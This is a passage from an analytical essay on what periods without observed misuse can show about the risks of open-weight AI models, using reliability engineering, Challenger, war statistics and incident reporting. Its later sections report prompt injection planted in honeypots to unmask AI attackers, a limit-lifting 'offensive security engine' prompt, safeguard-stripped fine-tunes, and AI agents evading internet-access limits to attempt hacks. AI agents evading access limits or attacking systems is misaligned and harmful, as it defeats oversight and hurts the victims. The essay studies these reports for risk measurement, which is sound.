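| 5 months | 50% |
| 1 year | 72% |
| 2 years | 82% |
| 10 years | 92% |
| 200 years | 95% |

A quiet record can make up for a lot of initial doubt when the regulator is judging the next month, but it adds almost nothing over the next two centuries, for which the regulator must have been 95% confident from the start. This suits a car company, which can keep each expansion small and take the cars off the road if something goes wrong. A developer cannot take back published weights, so the relevant period is as long as the model stays useful to attackers. The method therefore supports continued access to a hosted model much better than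 it supports an open release.

Growing use further shortens the period that the regulator's 72% covers. If the number of users has risen steadily from zero over the two years, the 72% covers about the next five months instead of the next year. If use has been doubling every six months, it covers just over three months.

Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident that a complex system based on machine learning has no chance of causing an accident, so they suggest that a rate too low to matter over the period in question can serve instead. A single accident also destroys all the confidence that the method provides. The method could therefore apply to biological attacks, but not to sexual deepfakes, which people have been making with open-weight models since 2022. It also requires that neither the cars nor the way people use them change, unless someone shows convincingly that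 the change does not reduce safety. For consumer cars under rapid development, the researchers expect this condition to hold only for the short periods between upgrades.

### Carrying a record over to a changed system

In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) work out when an old version's record can count for the new one. In their most favourable case, the new version is probably at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one turns out to be. For example, the new version might be the same car with an extra, independent system that can apply the brakes.

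The old record can then help a great deal, but until the new version has a record of its own, the guaranteed confidence that it meets a safety target cannot exceed the confidence that the change did no harm. If a regulator were 60% sure that a new AI model was no more dangerous than its predecessor, even a thousand years without observed misuse of the predecessor would guarantee only 60% confidence that the new one meets the target.

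If the regulator makes only the weaker assumption that new versions are usually at least as safe as old ones, a longer incident-free record for the old version can eventually reduce the guaranteed confidence in the new one, because a very safe predecessor is hard to match. For AI, ten years without misuse of GPT-2 might mainly show that criminals had no use for it, which gives no reassurance about a model that is good at hacking.

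An old record can also make people slow to recognise a new danger, as *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) points out. Suppose two analysts both expect a new model to lead to 0.05 attacks a year. The first treats older models' records as equal to ten years of experience with the new one, and the second treats them as equal to one year. If the new model then leads to two attacks in its first year, the first analyst's estimate rises to only 0.23 attacks a year, while the second's rises to about one. The paper recommends estimating how much the change affects reliability, which requires expert judgement because the old data cannot provide that estimate.

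A new model has no record on the day of its release, so the risk depends heavily on the chance that its safety assessment is wrong. Strigini (2025) gives an example with airliners. If 90% of newly certified types crash at most once in 10 million flights, but 10% are much worse and crash once in 100, a passenger on a new type faces a risk of about one in 1,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the 10%, so making the good types even safer would hardly change it.

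Accident-free operation gradually lowers this risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 missions. After 1,000 missions without an accident, the assessor can put the worst-case risk of the next mission at one in 10,000. That is ten times the claimed rate, but much lower than the worst-case risk of the first mission, when the assessor had only the claim to rely on.

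### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Shuttles had flown 24 missions before without such a disaster, although gas had damaged the rings on some of those flights. NASA officials had treated the flights' success as evidence that the damage was acceptable.

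The physicist Richard Feynman explains what was wrong with this in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials said there was a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all. If a new bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

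Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than others, so nobody could be sure it would not be three times deeper on the next. Challenger's last launch also took place in much colder weather than any earlier launch. Cold makes the rubber less able to seal a gap, so by the standards of IEC 61508 the earlier flights were not the same use.

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the run of safe flights hardly favoured either estimate. The damaged rings were much better evidence, and they supported the engineers' estimate.

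NASA had also changed what it counted as a failure. Aviation regulators counted any crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. When cracks kept appearing in the shuttle's engines, NASA began to count only blades that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. People who judge AI models can raise the threshold for misuse in the same way.

A hacker in Zhuhai had a DeepSeek model attempt several break-ins, and all of them failed. These failures are reassuring only if we know why they happened and have reason to think the cause will persist. If the model failed because it wasn't good enough, the next one may be good enough to succeed. A year with many failed attacks is therefore worse news than a year with no attacks, although a record of successful attacks would show zero for both.

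Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a related problem with records that lack detail. A self-driving car's safety monitor can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. If the log contains only the combined number of these mistakes, analysts can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

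### What the Kimi tests add

Tests of a model's abilities can help explain why it has done little damage so far. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They used ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports the results:

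| Model | Overall score | Tasks on which it gained full control of the target, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76.2% on average | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | Not reported |

These results are good news about K3, but they make its lack of observed misuse less informative about later models. If K3 could not take full control of any target in the test, it is unsurprising that nobody has been caught using it for such attacks. A safety engineer would treat an open-weight model that took full control of 20 of the 41 targets as a different system, and K3's record would be mostly irrelevant to that model.

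Such a model may not be far away. According to Bengio and colleagues' November 2025 update, open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and the gap had been shrinking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, published in June 2026, cites an estimate of six to twelve months from the research group Epoch AI. If the same gap applies to hacking, open-weight models will reach the leading American scores of July 2026 between January and July 2027. They could get there sooner, because some of the American models were not new in July, or later, because hacking ability may not advance at the same pace as general ability.

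Developers can also hold an ability back. On October 24, 2026, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro and said it planned to publish the weights by November 4. The company had removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the exercises it used in later training, but tried to keep the model's general coding skills. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

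On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the curbs. These scores can't be compared with K3's 32.2%, which came from a different test, ExploitBench. Bengio and colleagues consider this kind of filtering harder for users to undo than unlearning, which is important for weights that anyone can modify. But hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which a company that sells a coding model can't remove.

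Even with the curbs, K3.1 Pro scored higher on the test than K3. Applying K3's record to the new model assumes that the new model is no more useful to an attacker, and Moonshot's own figures are evidence against that. The case for counting the old record would have been much stronger if the curbs had brought the score down to K3's level. Tests before release can therefore show whether a new model is similar enough to an old one for the old one's record to matter.

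### Better defences and smaller steps

Supporters of open weights can reply that the environment may also become safer. If defences improve quickly enough, the top row of the growth table applies, and the two quiet years allow an expected 0.5 events next year instead of 1.5. Moonshot argues that open-weight models contribute by helping more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, including neglected old systems.

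Defences against hacking could plausibly keep pace with new models, since a patch can remove a flaw for everyone who installs it. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites early polling of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. A tool that often fails can still be useful to an attacker, but it is too unreliable for a hospital to let it rewrite the software that runs its equipment. Anyone who uses a period without observed misuse to predict the next year has to show that defences are keeping pace, just as critics have to show that the danger is growing.

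Supporters can also argue that gradual progress gives people time to react. Feynman's appendix lends this some support, since he thought that if the real chance of failure was not tiny, flights would show trouble and near failures within a reasonable number of trials, as the shuttle's did. If each open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, the first serious incidents may come while the damage is still limited.

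How much warning this gives depends on the size of the steps between models and the speed of reporting. For example, a developer might release four models six months apart, with attackers switching to each new one and misuse rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 events a year. The expected number of events in the 18 months before the fourth release would be 0.7, which gives a 50% chance of at least one. If the developer instead skipped the middle two models and released the fourth six months after the first, the chance of an earlier event would be only 10%.

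Small steps help much less if events are reported slowly. With an average reporting delay of one year, the chance that the public has heard of any event before the fourth release falls from 50% to 23%. Small steps can also make people complacent about a rising total, because each model looks much like the one before.

A developer could take a smaller step by offering a model through its own servers before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. This is close to what Bishop and colleagues recommend for cars, and it gives the developer a chance to find problems while it can still withdraw the model. But the hosted model has filters and usage logs, which downloaded copies may lack. A quiet trial period is therefore good evidence about the hosted service but much weaker evidence about what people will do with the weights.

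## What quiet says about rare and very severe events

Trouble from a model may not start small, although developers who release models in small steps hope it will. Most of the expected harm could come from a kind of event so rare that nobody has seen one yet.

Suppose that criminals use one model to commit an average of ten frauds a year, each costing $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and the chance of a year without any fraud is about 1 in 22,000. A second model creates a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $10 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million a year, but the chance of three years without a disaster is 97%. Someone who compared the two models' records over three years would probably judge the second to be safer, even though its expected loss is ten times as high.

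Insurers avoid this mistake by estimating separately how often events happen and how much each one costs. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply the same approach to AI:

**expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event**

Analysts normally estimate the average loss per event by dividing the total damage by the number of events, which is impossible when there have been no events. After three quiet years, the rule of three still puts an upper bound of one event a year on the rate, but nothing similar bounds the loss per event. Even an analyst who knew that a disaster would cost $10 billion could conclude only that the expected loss was at most $10 billion a year, a hundred times the true figure.

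Carpenter and colleagues also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. They propose writing detailed scenarios of disasters that have not happened and having insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. A US government programme already does part of this for terrorism. It asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

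An analyst who counts only past events leaves out the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet. An underwriter can estimate that risk, but nobody can check the estimate against an actual disaster. Carpenter and colleagues' basic calculation assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which seems optimistic if the same frightening stories have raised all their estimates. The paper treats estimates inflated by anxiety as a separate problem.

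### Heavy tails

Losses are "heavy-tailed" when rare events are so much larger than typical ones that they can dominate the total. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical in which Americans' heights are heavy-tailed but have the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past Americans lined up in random order would see one tiny person after another, and could easily conclude that nobody was tall.

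The heights in this example follow a power law, in which the chance that an event is larger than $x$ is proportional to

$x^{-(\alpha-1)}$

The lower $\alpha$ is, the more common very large events are. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset estimates an $\alpha$ of 1.53. At that value, wars above any given death toll are only 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that toll, so the few largest wars account for most of the deaths. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) puts $\alpha$ at about 2.4 for terrorist attacks that kill at least ten people. The same ratio for these attacks is 25, so the smaller attacks account for a larger share of the deaths.

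Nobody has enough cases to estimate $\alpha$ for AI misuse, and it probably differs between types of harm. The pattern for engineered diseases might be closer to the one for wars, because an outbreak can keep growing after the attacker has stopped.

### How long a calm has to last

Countries have fought fewer large wars since 1945 than before, and researchers disagree about whether the world has become more peaceful or has been lucky. Clauset's 2018 analysis covers 95 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003. Large wars are defined as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. From 1823 to 1939, a large war began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003, there were only five, or one every 12.8 years.

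Clauset tested whether luck could explain this by simulating histories in which the danger had not changed. Each war kept its real starting date but received a size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95 wars. In 62% of these histories, at least one 64-year stretch had five or fewer large wars. Such a calm would therefore not be unusual even if the danger had stayed the same.

Clauset then calculated how long the calm would have to last to count as a real change at the usual 95% standard. If large wars kept starting at the slower postwar rate, it would have to last about another 100 years after 2003. With no more large wars at all, it could be only a few decades shorter. In an interview for Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, Clauset gives a range of 100 to 140 years. By comparison, open-weight models probably became good enough at biology to matter no more than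 a year ago.

The calm is still some evidence of change. The 62% figure covers a calm anywhere in the 181 years, but people had reason to single out the period after the Second World War. For a period chosen in advance, a simple Poisson calculation gives about a 15% chance of five or fewer large wars at the average rate for the whole record. Five large wars in 64 years are also more than five times as likely if the rate halved after 1939 as if it stayed the same, though this comparison overstates the evidence for a change because the halved rate was chosen to fit the data. Clauset accepts that the risk may have fallen, but thinks it cannot have fallen dramatically.

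The result also depends on the unit. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, measure deaths per 100,000 people in the world, because they want to know how likely a random person is to die in a war. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so fast that this measure nearly always makes violence appear to decline. Measures with and without the population adjustment are both legitimate, but they suit different questions, as do misuse per download and misuse per year.

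Clauset told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who fought each war and why, might need fewer years of peace. Clauset is an optimist partly because he thinks other research has shown convincingly that democracy, alliances and trade reduce the risk of war.

### Small attacks before large ones

Small attacks would be a useful warning if they reliably came before large ones, since nobody can wait a century to decide whether to publish a model. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that small attacks will come first. He reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it 1,000 times more effective, and someone's anthrax letters might kill two people instead of one. He expects governments to panic at that point and "ban everything", long before anyone can wipe out whole towns. Most bioterrorists have been very ineffective, and the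 median bioterrorist attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed nobody.

This is partly an argument about politics. Alexander thinks people hate preparing for disasters but readily react, or overreact, once one has begun. Campaigning for early action is therefore worthwhile only if the first small disaster would come too late to help. Alexander thinks this is true of a superintelligent AI planning a takeover, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of criminals who misuse open-weight models. Those criminals might do billions of dollars of damage before people react, and Alexander admits that accepting this sounds callous.

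Alexander concedes one strong counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI makes attacks twice as effective and the time it makes them 1,000 times as effective. That increase takes about nine doublings. The table shows the chance that no attack occurs during that period, for invented rates of AI progress and attacks.

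| Time for effectiveness to double | Time from 2 to 1,000 times as effective | Chance of no attack, at one a year | Chance of no attack, at one every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 years | 0.01% | 17% |
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 1% | 41% |
| 2 months | 1.5 years | 22% | 74% |

If attacks are fairly common, or progress is slow, Alexander is probably right that a small attack will come before a severe one. In the bottom right corner of the table, there will probably be no small attack to serve as a warning.

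Alexander first replies that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. Going from one attack every five years to one a year would cut the chance of no warning in the fastest case from 74% to 22%. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, give this some support. They break the expected harm from terrorism into the rate of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of each attack. They judge that AI-assisted planning is likely to raise the number of attempts and the success rate. They consider greater severity only a "realistic possibility", because carrying out an attack is still physically difficult. If they are right, attacks should become more frequent before they become much deadlier. But they judge only the direction of each change, and a 5% rise in attempts would hardly affect the figures in the table.

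Hacking has already got people's attention, but a government alarmed by it may respond by improving computer security, which does nothing about biological viruses. The government also may not know which models to restrict. For example, the model used in the attack on Taiwan's government was not identified.

A small biological attack could be just as hard to interpret. Nobody would take two deaths from anthrax letters as a sign that attacks had become twice as effective, since one attacker can easily be luckier than another. Investigators would also have to find out that AI had helped. The authorities took about a year just to establish that the Oregon salad-bar outbreak was deliberate. At the fastest pace in the table, attacks would become 64 times more effective in that time.

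The response also has to come before the really dangerous model is public, so Alexander's argument is much stronger for a series of modest releases than for a single large step.

### What small attacks can show

Even without a dramatic warning, a count of small attacks can be informative. Take a type of attack that happened once a year on average before a model's release. If three occur in the three years afterwards, that matches the old rate exactly, while a doubled rate would have produced six on average. The likelihood ratio is

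$2^3 \times e^{-3} \approx 0.4$

so the odds that the rate has doubled fall by a factor of about 2.5. Someone who thought a doubling had a 50% chance should lower that to 28%. With no attacks at all, the odds would have fallen by a factor of 20, and with six attacks they would have risen by a factor of about three. Three years of small attacks can therefore settle more than decades without an epidemic, even when the record is not quiet.

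Whether this is also evidence about catastrophes depends on how small attacks are related to large ones. Clauset and Woodard studied 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. They removed the September 11, 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their figure. The deadliest remaining attack had killed about 500. From the remaining attacks, they estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack on the scale of September 11 during those 40 years, depending on the type of curve they fitted. Data that stopped in 1998 gave a similar result. An analyst in 1998 could have seen that such an attack was quite possible, although nothing close to it had happened.

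In Clauset and Woodard's forecasts, the risk of a huge attack rises with the total number of attacks. They put the risk for 2012 to 2021 at 4% to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, and at 19% to 46% with 2,000. By this reasoning, if a new model left the number of small attacks unchanged, that would be some reassurance about large ones too.

A quiet period would not be reassuring if the model made each attack deadlier without making attacks more common. A fall in $\alpha$ from 2.4 to 2.2 would triple the share of attacks as deadly as September 11, from about one in 2,600 of those that kill at least ten people to one in 850. Detecting that change from death tolls would take about 200 attacks that each killed at least ten people.

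The method also assumes that the same process produces attacks of every size, and that it stays the same over time. This is plausible for bombs, since a group that can build a small one can often build a larger one. It is much less plausible for biology. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks have been rare at all sizes, so there is little to extrapolate from. Alexander points out that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not scale, and a contagious virus requires different skills. A hundred failed anthrax letters would show that many people wanted to kill, but would be little evidence of whether any of them could make a virus. For hacking, small attacks are better evidence about large ones, because breaking into a clinic and a power company can involve the same flaws and tools.

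### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

Some disasters would kill everyone who might have recorded them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that history makes such disasters look rarer than they are. In their example, there was a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption during the past million years, and humanity had only a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption, five have an eruption and survivors, and 45 have an eruption and no survivors. Among the 55 histories with people left, only five contain an eruption, or 9%. People who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, people would never find one in their past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for disasters that nobody could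 survive.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this overlooks that survival is itself evidence. One can check this by comparing the example with a safer world, where the chance of an eruption was 5%. Humanity survives in 55% of the dangerous world's histories and 95.5% of the safer world's, so being alive favours the safer world, with a likelihood ratio of 0.58 (dangerous to safer). Among survivors, 91% in the dangerous world and 99.5% in the safer one find no eruption in their past, a ratio of 0.91. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.53. An observer on Mars, in no danger from the volcano, would get the same ratio from seeing no eruption, because 50% divided by 95% is also 0.53.

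The selection effect is therefore real, but the evidence from survival cancels it out. This holds only if people may treat their own existence as evidence, as Thomas argues they should.

The dispute hardly matters for most misuse of AI, because plenty of people would survive to count the cases. Even by Ćirković and colleagues' formula, if humanity had a 99% chance of surviving a disaster, survivors would underestimate the chance of that disaster by only about 1%. This error is a much smaller problem than unreported attacks.

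### Permanent releases and the value of waiting

A developer has to decide about a release without knowing how likely a disaster is or how bad it could be. Waiting is worthwhile if it produces information that could change the decision. But Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises a study in which the economist Joshua Gans argues that some harms are hard to assess until people use a system. Slowing down then makes little sense, provided that someone can withdraw or fix the system later. Gans's argument is weaker for open weights, because their release is irreversible.

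In a hypothetical example, a model brings society $2 billion of benefits a year for ten years. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also does $5 billion of damage a year for as long as people can use it. A year of either good tests or real use would reveal whether it is dangerous.

| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Never release the model | $0 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish the weights | $13.5 billion |
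| Publish the weights now | $15 billion |
| Test for a year, then publish the weights only if the model is safe | $16.2 billion |
| Offer the model through the developer's servers for a year, then publish the weights or withdraw it | $17.7 billion |

Waiting without learning anything is worse than publishing now, and a developer learns little from a quiet year if nobody has used the model. Testing is better than publishing now because it avoids the one mistake the developer could not correct. Hosting the model on the developer's own servers for a year is best because people get the benefits in the meantime. In reality, the developer would learn less about the danger of open weights from hosted use than the example assumes.

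Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a similar problem for whole economies in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, society learns about the risks of misuse over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that do not bear all the damage will not choose the best pace. In the example, a developer that kept the profits and paid none of the $5 billion a year would publish immediately.

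The example also shows why people who agree about the risk can disagree about the release. With benefits of $2 billion a year, testing first is better than publishing now if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 6%. With benefits of $3 billion a year, the threshold is 13%. So if everyone accepts a 10% chance, they should test the less useful model first and publish the more useful one now.

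Withholding also prevents less harm if attackers can get what they need elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes this in a formula for society's welfare, which subtracts a cost for each year of delay and the harm that occurs before and after release. The formula also accounts for the possibility that attackers acquire the capability from other sources while the developer waits, and that defenders use the time to prepare. If half the damage in the example would have happened anyway, the threshold for testing before release rises from 6% to 29%, even with benefits of only $2 billion a year.

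Using an upper bound instead of a best estimate can reverse the decision. Suppose everyone agrees, based on tests and the record of older models, that the chance of danger is at most 10% and most likely 2%. A regulator who plans for the worst case would require the year of testing because 10% is above the 6% threshold, while a developer who goes by the best estimate would publish now because 2% is below it.

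## What observations would settle the dispute

A regulator who plans for a 10% risk and a developer who expects 2% would disagree less if new evidence brought those figures closer together. Another year without observed misuse will seldom do this unless both wrote down in advance how many events they expected, over what period, and what share of events observers would detect. Without those predictions, each can decide afterwards what the lack of observed misuse meant.

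### A statement written before the release

The following example of such a statement covers one harm, break-ins by attackers who run a downloaded model. Model X and all the numbers are invented.

- Event: an attacker running a copy of Model X on private hardware uses it to break into an organisation, and steals data or stops a system from working. Failed attempts and attacks through hosted copies go on separate lists.
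- Evidence: logs, seized files or recovered software identify Model X.
- Period: January 1 to December 31, 2027, with a second count a year later to catch late reports.
- Expected number of break-ins: 40 according to a critic of the release, 2 according to a supporter.
- Detection: both sides accept that observers eventually trace and report 10% of such break-ins, after an average delay of four months.

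With that delay, the first year provides only 0.68 years of effective exposure. The critic therefore expects 40 × 0.68 × 10% = 2.7 public cases by the end of December, and the supporter expects 0.14. The table shows how each result should change the opinion of someone who initially considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right.

| Public cases in the first year | Odds of the critic's forecast change by a factor of | Probability that the critic's forecast is right |
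|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 30 | 97% |
| 3 | 600 | 99.8% |

A year without observed misuse would count heavily against this critic's view, and two cases would count as heavily against the supporter's. A single case would barely favor either view, though without agreed numbers a critic would probably present it as proof.

The weakest assumption is that observers would trace 10% of break-ins to Model X. If they would trace only 1%, the same quiet year leaves the critic's forecast with a 44% probability, and a critic who has lost the bet will be tempted to argue that the rate was that low. The two sides can test the figure by having security teams stage 50 break-ins with Model X at organisations that agree to it, then counting how many the usual investigators trace to the model. If they trace five, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 22%. A quiet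 year would then leave the critic's forecast with a probability of 30% at the low end of that interval and less than 1% at the high end. That range is wide, and real attackers may cover their tracks better than staged ones, but the test would still give a better estimate than a guess.

The statement should also describe the attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers describe them before testing a model, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial. It lists six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These attributes affect the detection probability as well as the danger. For example, the critic's 40 break-ins might consist of 30 by ordinary criminals, of which observers trace 13%, and 10 by state groups, of which they trace 1%. Observers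 would still trace 10% overall, but a year without observed misuse would be evidence almost entirely about the ordinary criminals.

This approach works for break-ins, where the two forecasts differ by dozens of events a year, but not for epidemics that one side expects once in 70 years and the other once in 300. For disasters that rare, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government extend its pricing exercise with insurers from terrorism to the most severe AI risks. The prices would put the estimates on record, although nobody could tell from a single year whether they were right.

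### Predictions about the first major attack

In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by the computer scientist Stephen Casper and several co-authors. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

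Casper discussed the work in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The group counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that some AI laws also use. Casper expects the model involved will probably be either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

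An attack that relied on a well-safeguarded closed model would count against this forecast. But a supporter of open weights could accept the forecast, because it groups open-weight models with badly protected closed ones. A forecast that separated the two would be more useful. Suppose a critic gives an 80% chance that the first major attack will involve an open-weight model, and a supporter gives 40%. If it does, the odds shift by a factor of two towards the critic. If it involves a closed model, they shift by a factor of three towards the supporter. One attack can't shift the odds further than that, and it wouldn't shift them at all if investigators failed to identify the model, as happened in Taiwan.

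Only an attack, not years without one, can test a forecast about how an attack will happen. Casper hopes the paper will help prevent the first attack or, if one happens anyway, lead to a better-informed discussion afterwards so that there isn't a second or third.

### Decoys

Security researchers set up honeypots, which are decoy computers that look worth attacking but exist only to record what attackers do. A honeypot's operator knows exactly how long it was exposed and can log everything that reaches it, which avoids two of the main problems with a record without observed misuse.

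The first decoys designed to catch AI agents appeared in late 2024, according to *Say Shibboleth* (2026). They contain hidden text that a human attacker would ignore but a language model may treat as an instruction. The text can make the agent reveal that it is an AI or sabotage its own attack. One later system, BlackSea, plants files that run code on the attacker's machine if the attacker takes them. When someone runs a downloaded model, no company holds logs that investigators could use, but this code can still yield a fingerprint of the attacking system. Running it on the attacker's machine also raises legal questions.

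However, developers increasingly train models to resist hidden instructions, and agents can learn to spot decoys. *Say Shibboleth* cites an AI hacking tool called Rouxii that identified 97% of open-source decoys when its prompt described what to look for, and 19% when it didn't.

What can be learned from a decoy that records no attacks depends heavily on how often AI agents recognise and avoid decoys. Fourteen decoys running for four weeks provide about 1.1 years of combined exposure. If no agent attacked any of them, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the attack rate at about 2.8 per decoy per year. That limit rises to 3.5 if agents avoid 19% of decoys, and to 93 if they avoid 97%.

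The security company Vectoral ran a network of this size in late 2026, but to catch people looking for free access to AI, not AI agents breaking into computers. Its 14 decoys imitated servers with language models accidentally left open to anyone. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses in four weeks. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. About three-quarters of the requests only checked what was on the servers, for example which models were available. Requests for a model to generate anything came from only about 6% of the addresses, roughly 700. One prompt told the model that it was "an offensive security engine" with every safety layer disabled.

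These counts suggest that people who can't afford the hardware for a big model may try to use someone else's. But they don't measure attacks, and a company that sells protection against fraud has an interest in publishing large counts. TeamT5's researchers thought that cost was keeping hackers away from Kimi K3. If they were right, open servers could make cost less of an obstacle.

### Modified models and old logs

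Sites that share models can at least see which modified versions people upload. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. They are easy to find by searching for words such as "uncensored".

Many people who want an uncensored model have no criminal purpose, so 7,000 models are not 7,000 cases of misuse. But downloads of uncensored versions would measure exposure better than total downloads, and an advance statement could use them. If the uncensored versions of a new model had been downloaded a million times and those of the previous model only ten thousand times, a year without observed misuse of the previous model would be weak evidence about the new one.

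Companies that host open-weight models can log requests, so they could publish how many accounts they closed for attempted hacking or weapons work, and which models those accounts used. Casper and colleagues treat better information about real-world use as a research goal in its own right. The counts would leave out everyone who runs a model privately, so they would set a minimum.

Researchers can also search records kept for other purposes. In September 2026, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, examined the scans of a web security service. They found that AI agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access, and had tried three times to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. The activity went back at least to March 6, at least two months before the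 earliest incidents then known. Cable and colleagues linked some of it to OpenAI's agents, so this was not misuse of an open-weight model. But anyone who had concluded that there was no such activity in the spring of 2026 would have been wrong, and the evidence had been available for six months. A period without observed misuse of an open-weight model should therefore be checked again later.

### Who has to report

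Decoys have no real victims, so they cannot show how much harm attackers do. Incident-reporting laws could help measure that harm, but existing ones fit open-weight models badly. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds as Casper's group, 50 casualties or $1 billion, and applies them to each incident separately. If attackers used one model in 40 break-ins that each cost $30 million, the total damage would be $1.2 billion, but no single break-in would come near the threshold.

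SB 53 and the EU's AI Act rely on developers to report incidents. A developer that can't see how people use its weights has little to report, so an official list with no open-weight cases would be almost no evidence that such cases are rare.

The EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, are a better template because they require the firms that suffer an incident to report it. Those firms must also combine incidents that share a root cause. The reporting thresholds, which include 100,000 affected clients or a financial impact of more than €100,000, are far lower than California's. If victims in other industries had a similar duty, and had to record any sign of which AI model the attacker used, the reports would cover downloaded models as well as hosted ones.

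Gomez and colleagues also point to rules that apply before serious harm occurs. International aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. A duty to report failed AI attacks would help both supporters and critics, because failures are probably more common than successes and would show sooner whether the danger was growing.

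### Estimating what two lists both missed

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and seeing how many of them turn up in the next.

Suppose a government agency knows of 40 break-ins with open-weight models in a year, security firms know of 30, and 12 cases are on both lists. The firms found 12 of the agency's 40 cases, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all break-ins, then their 30 cases are 30% of the total, which must be about 100. In general:

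**estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B / cases on both lists**

The two lists together contain 58 different cases, so about 42 are missing from both.

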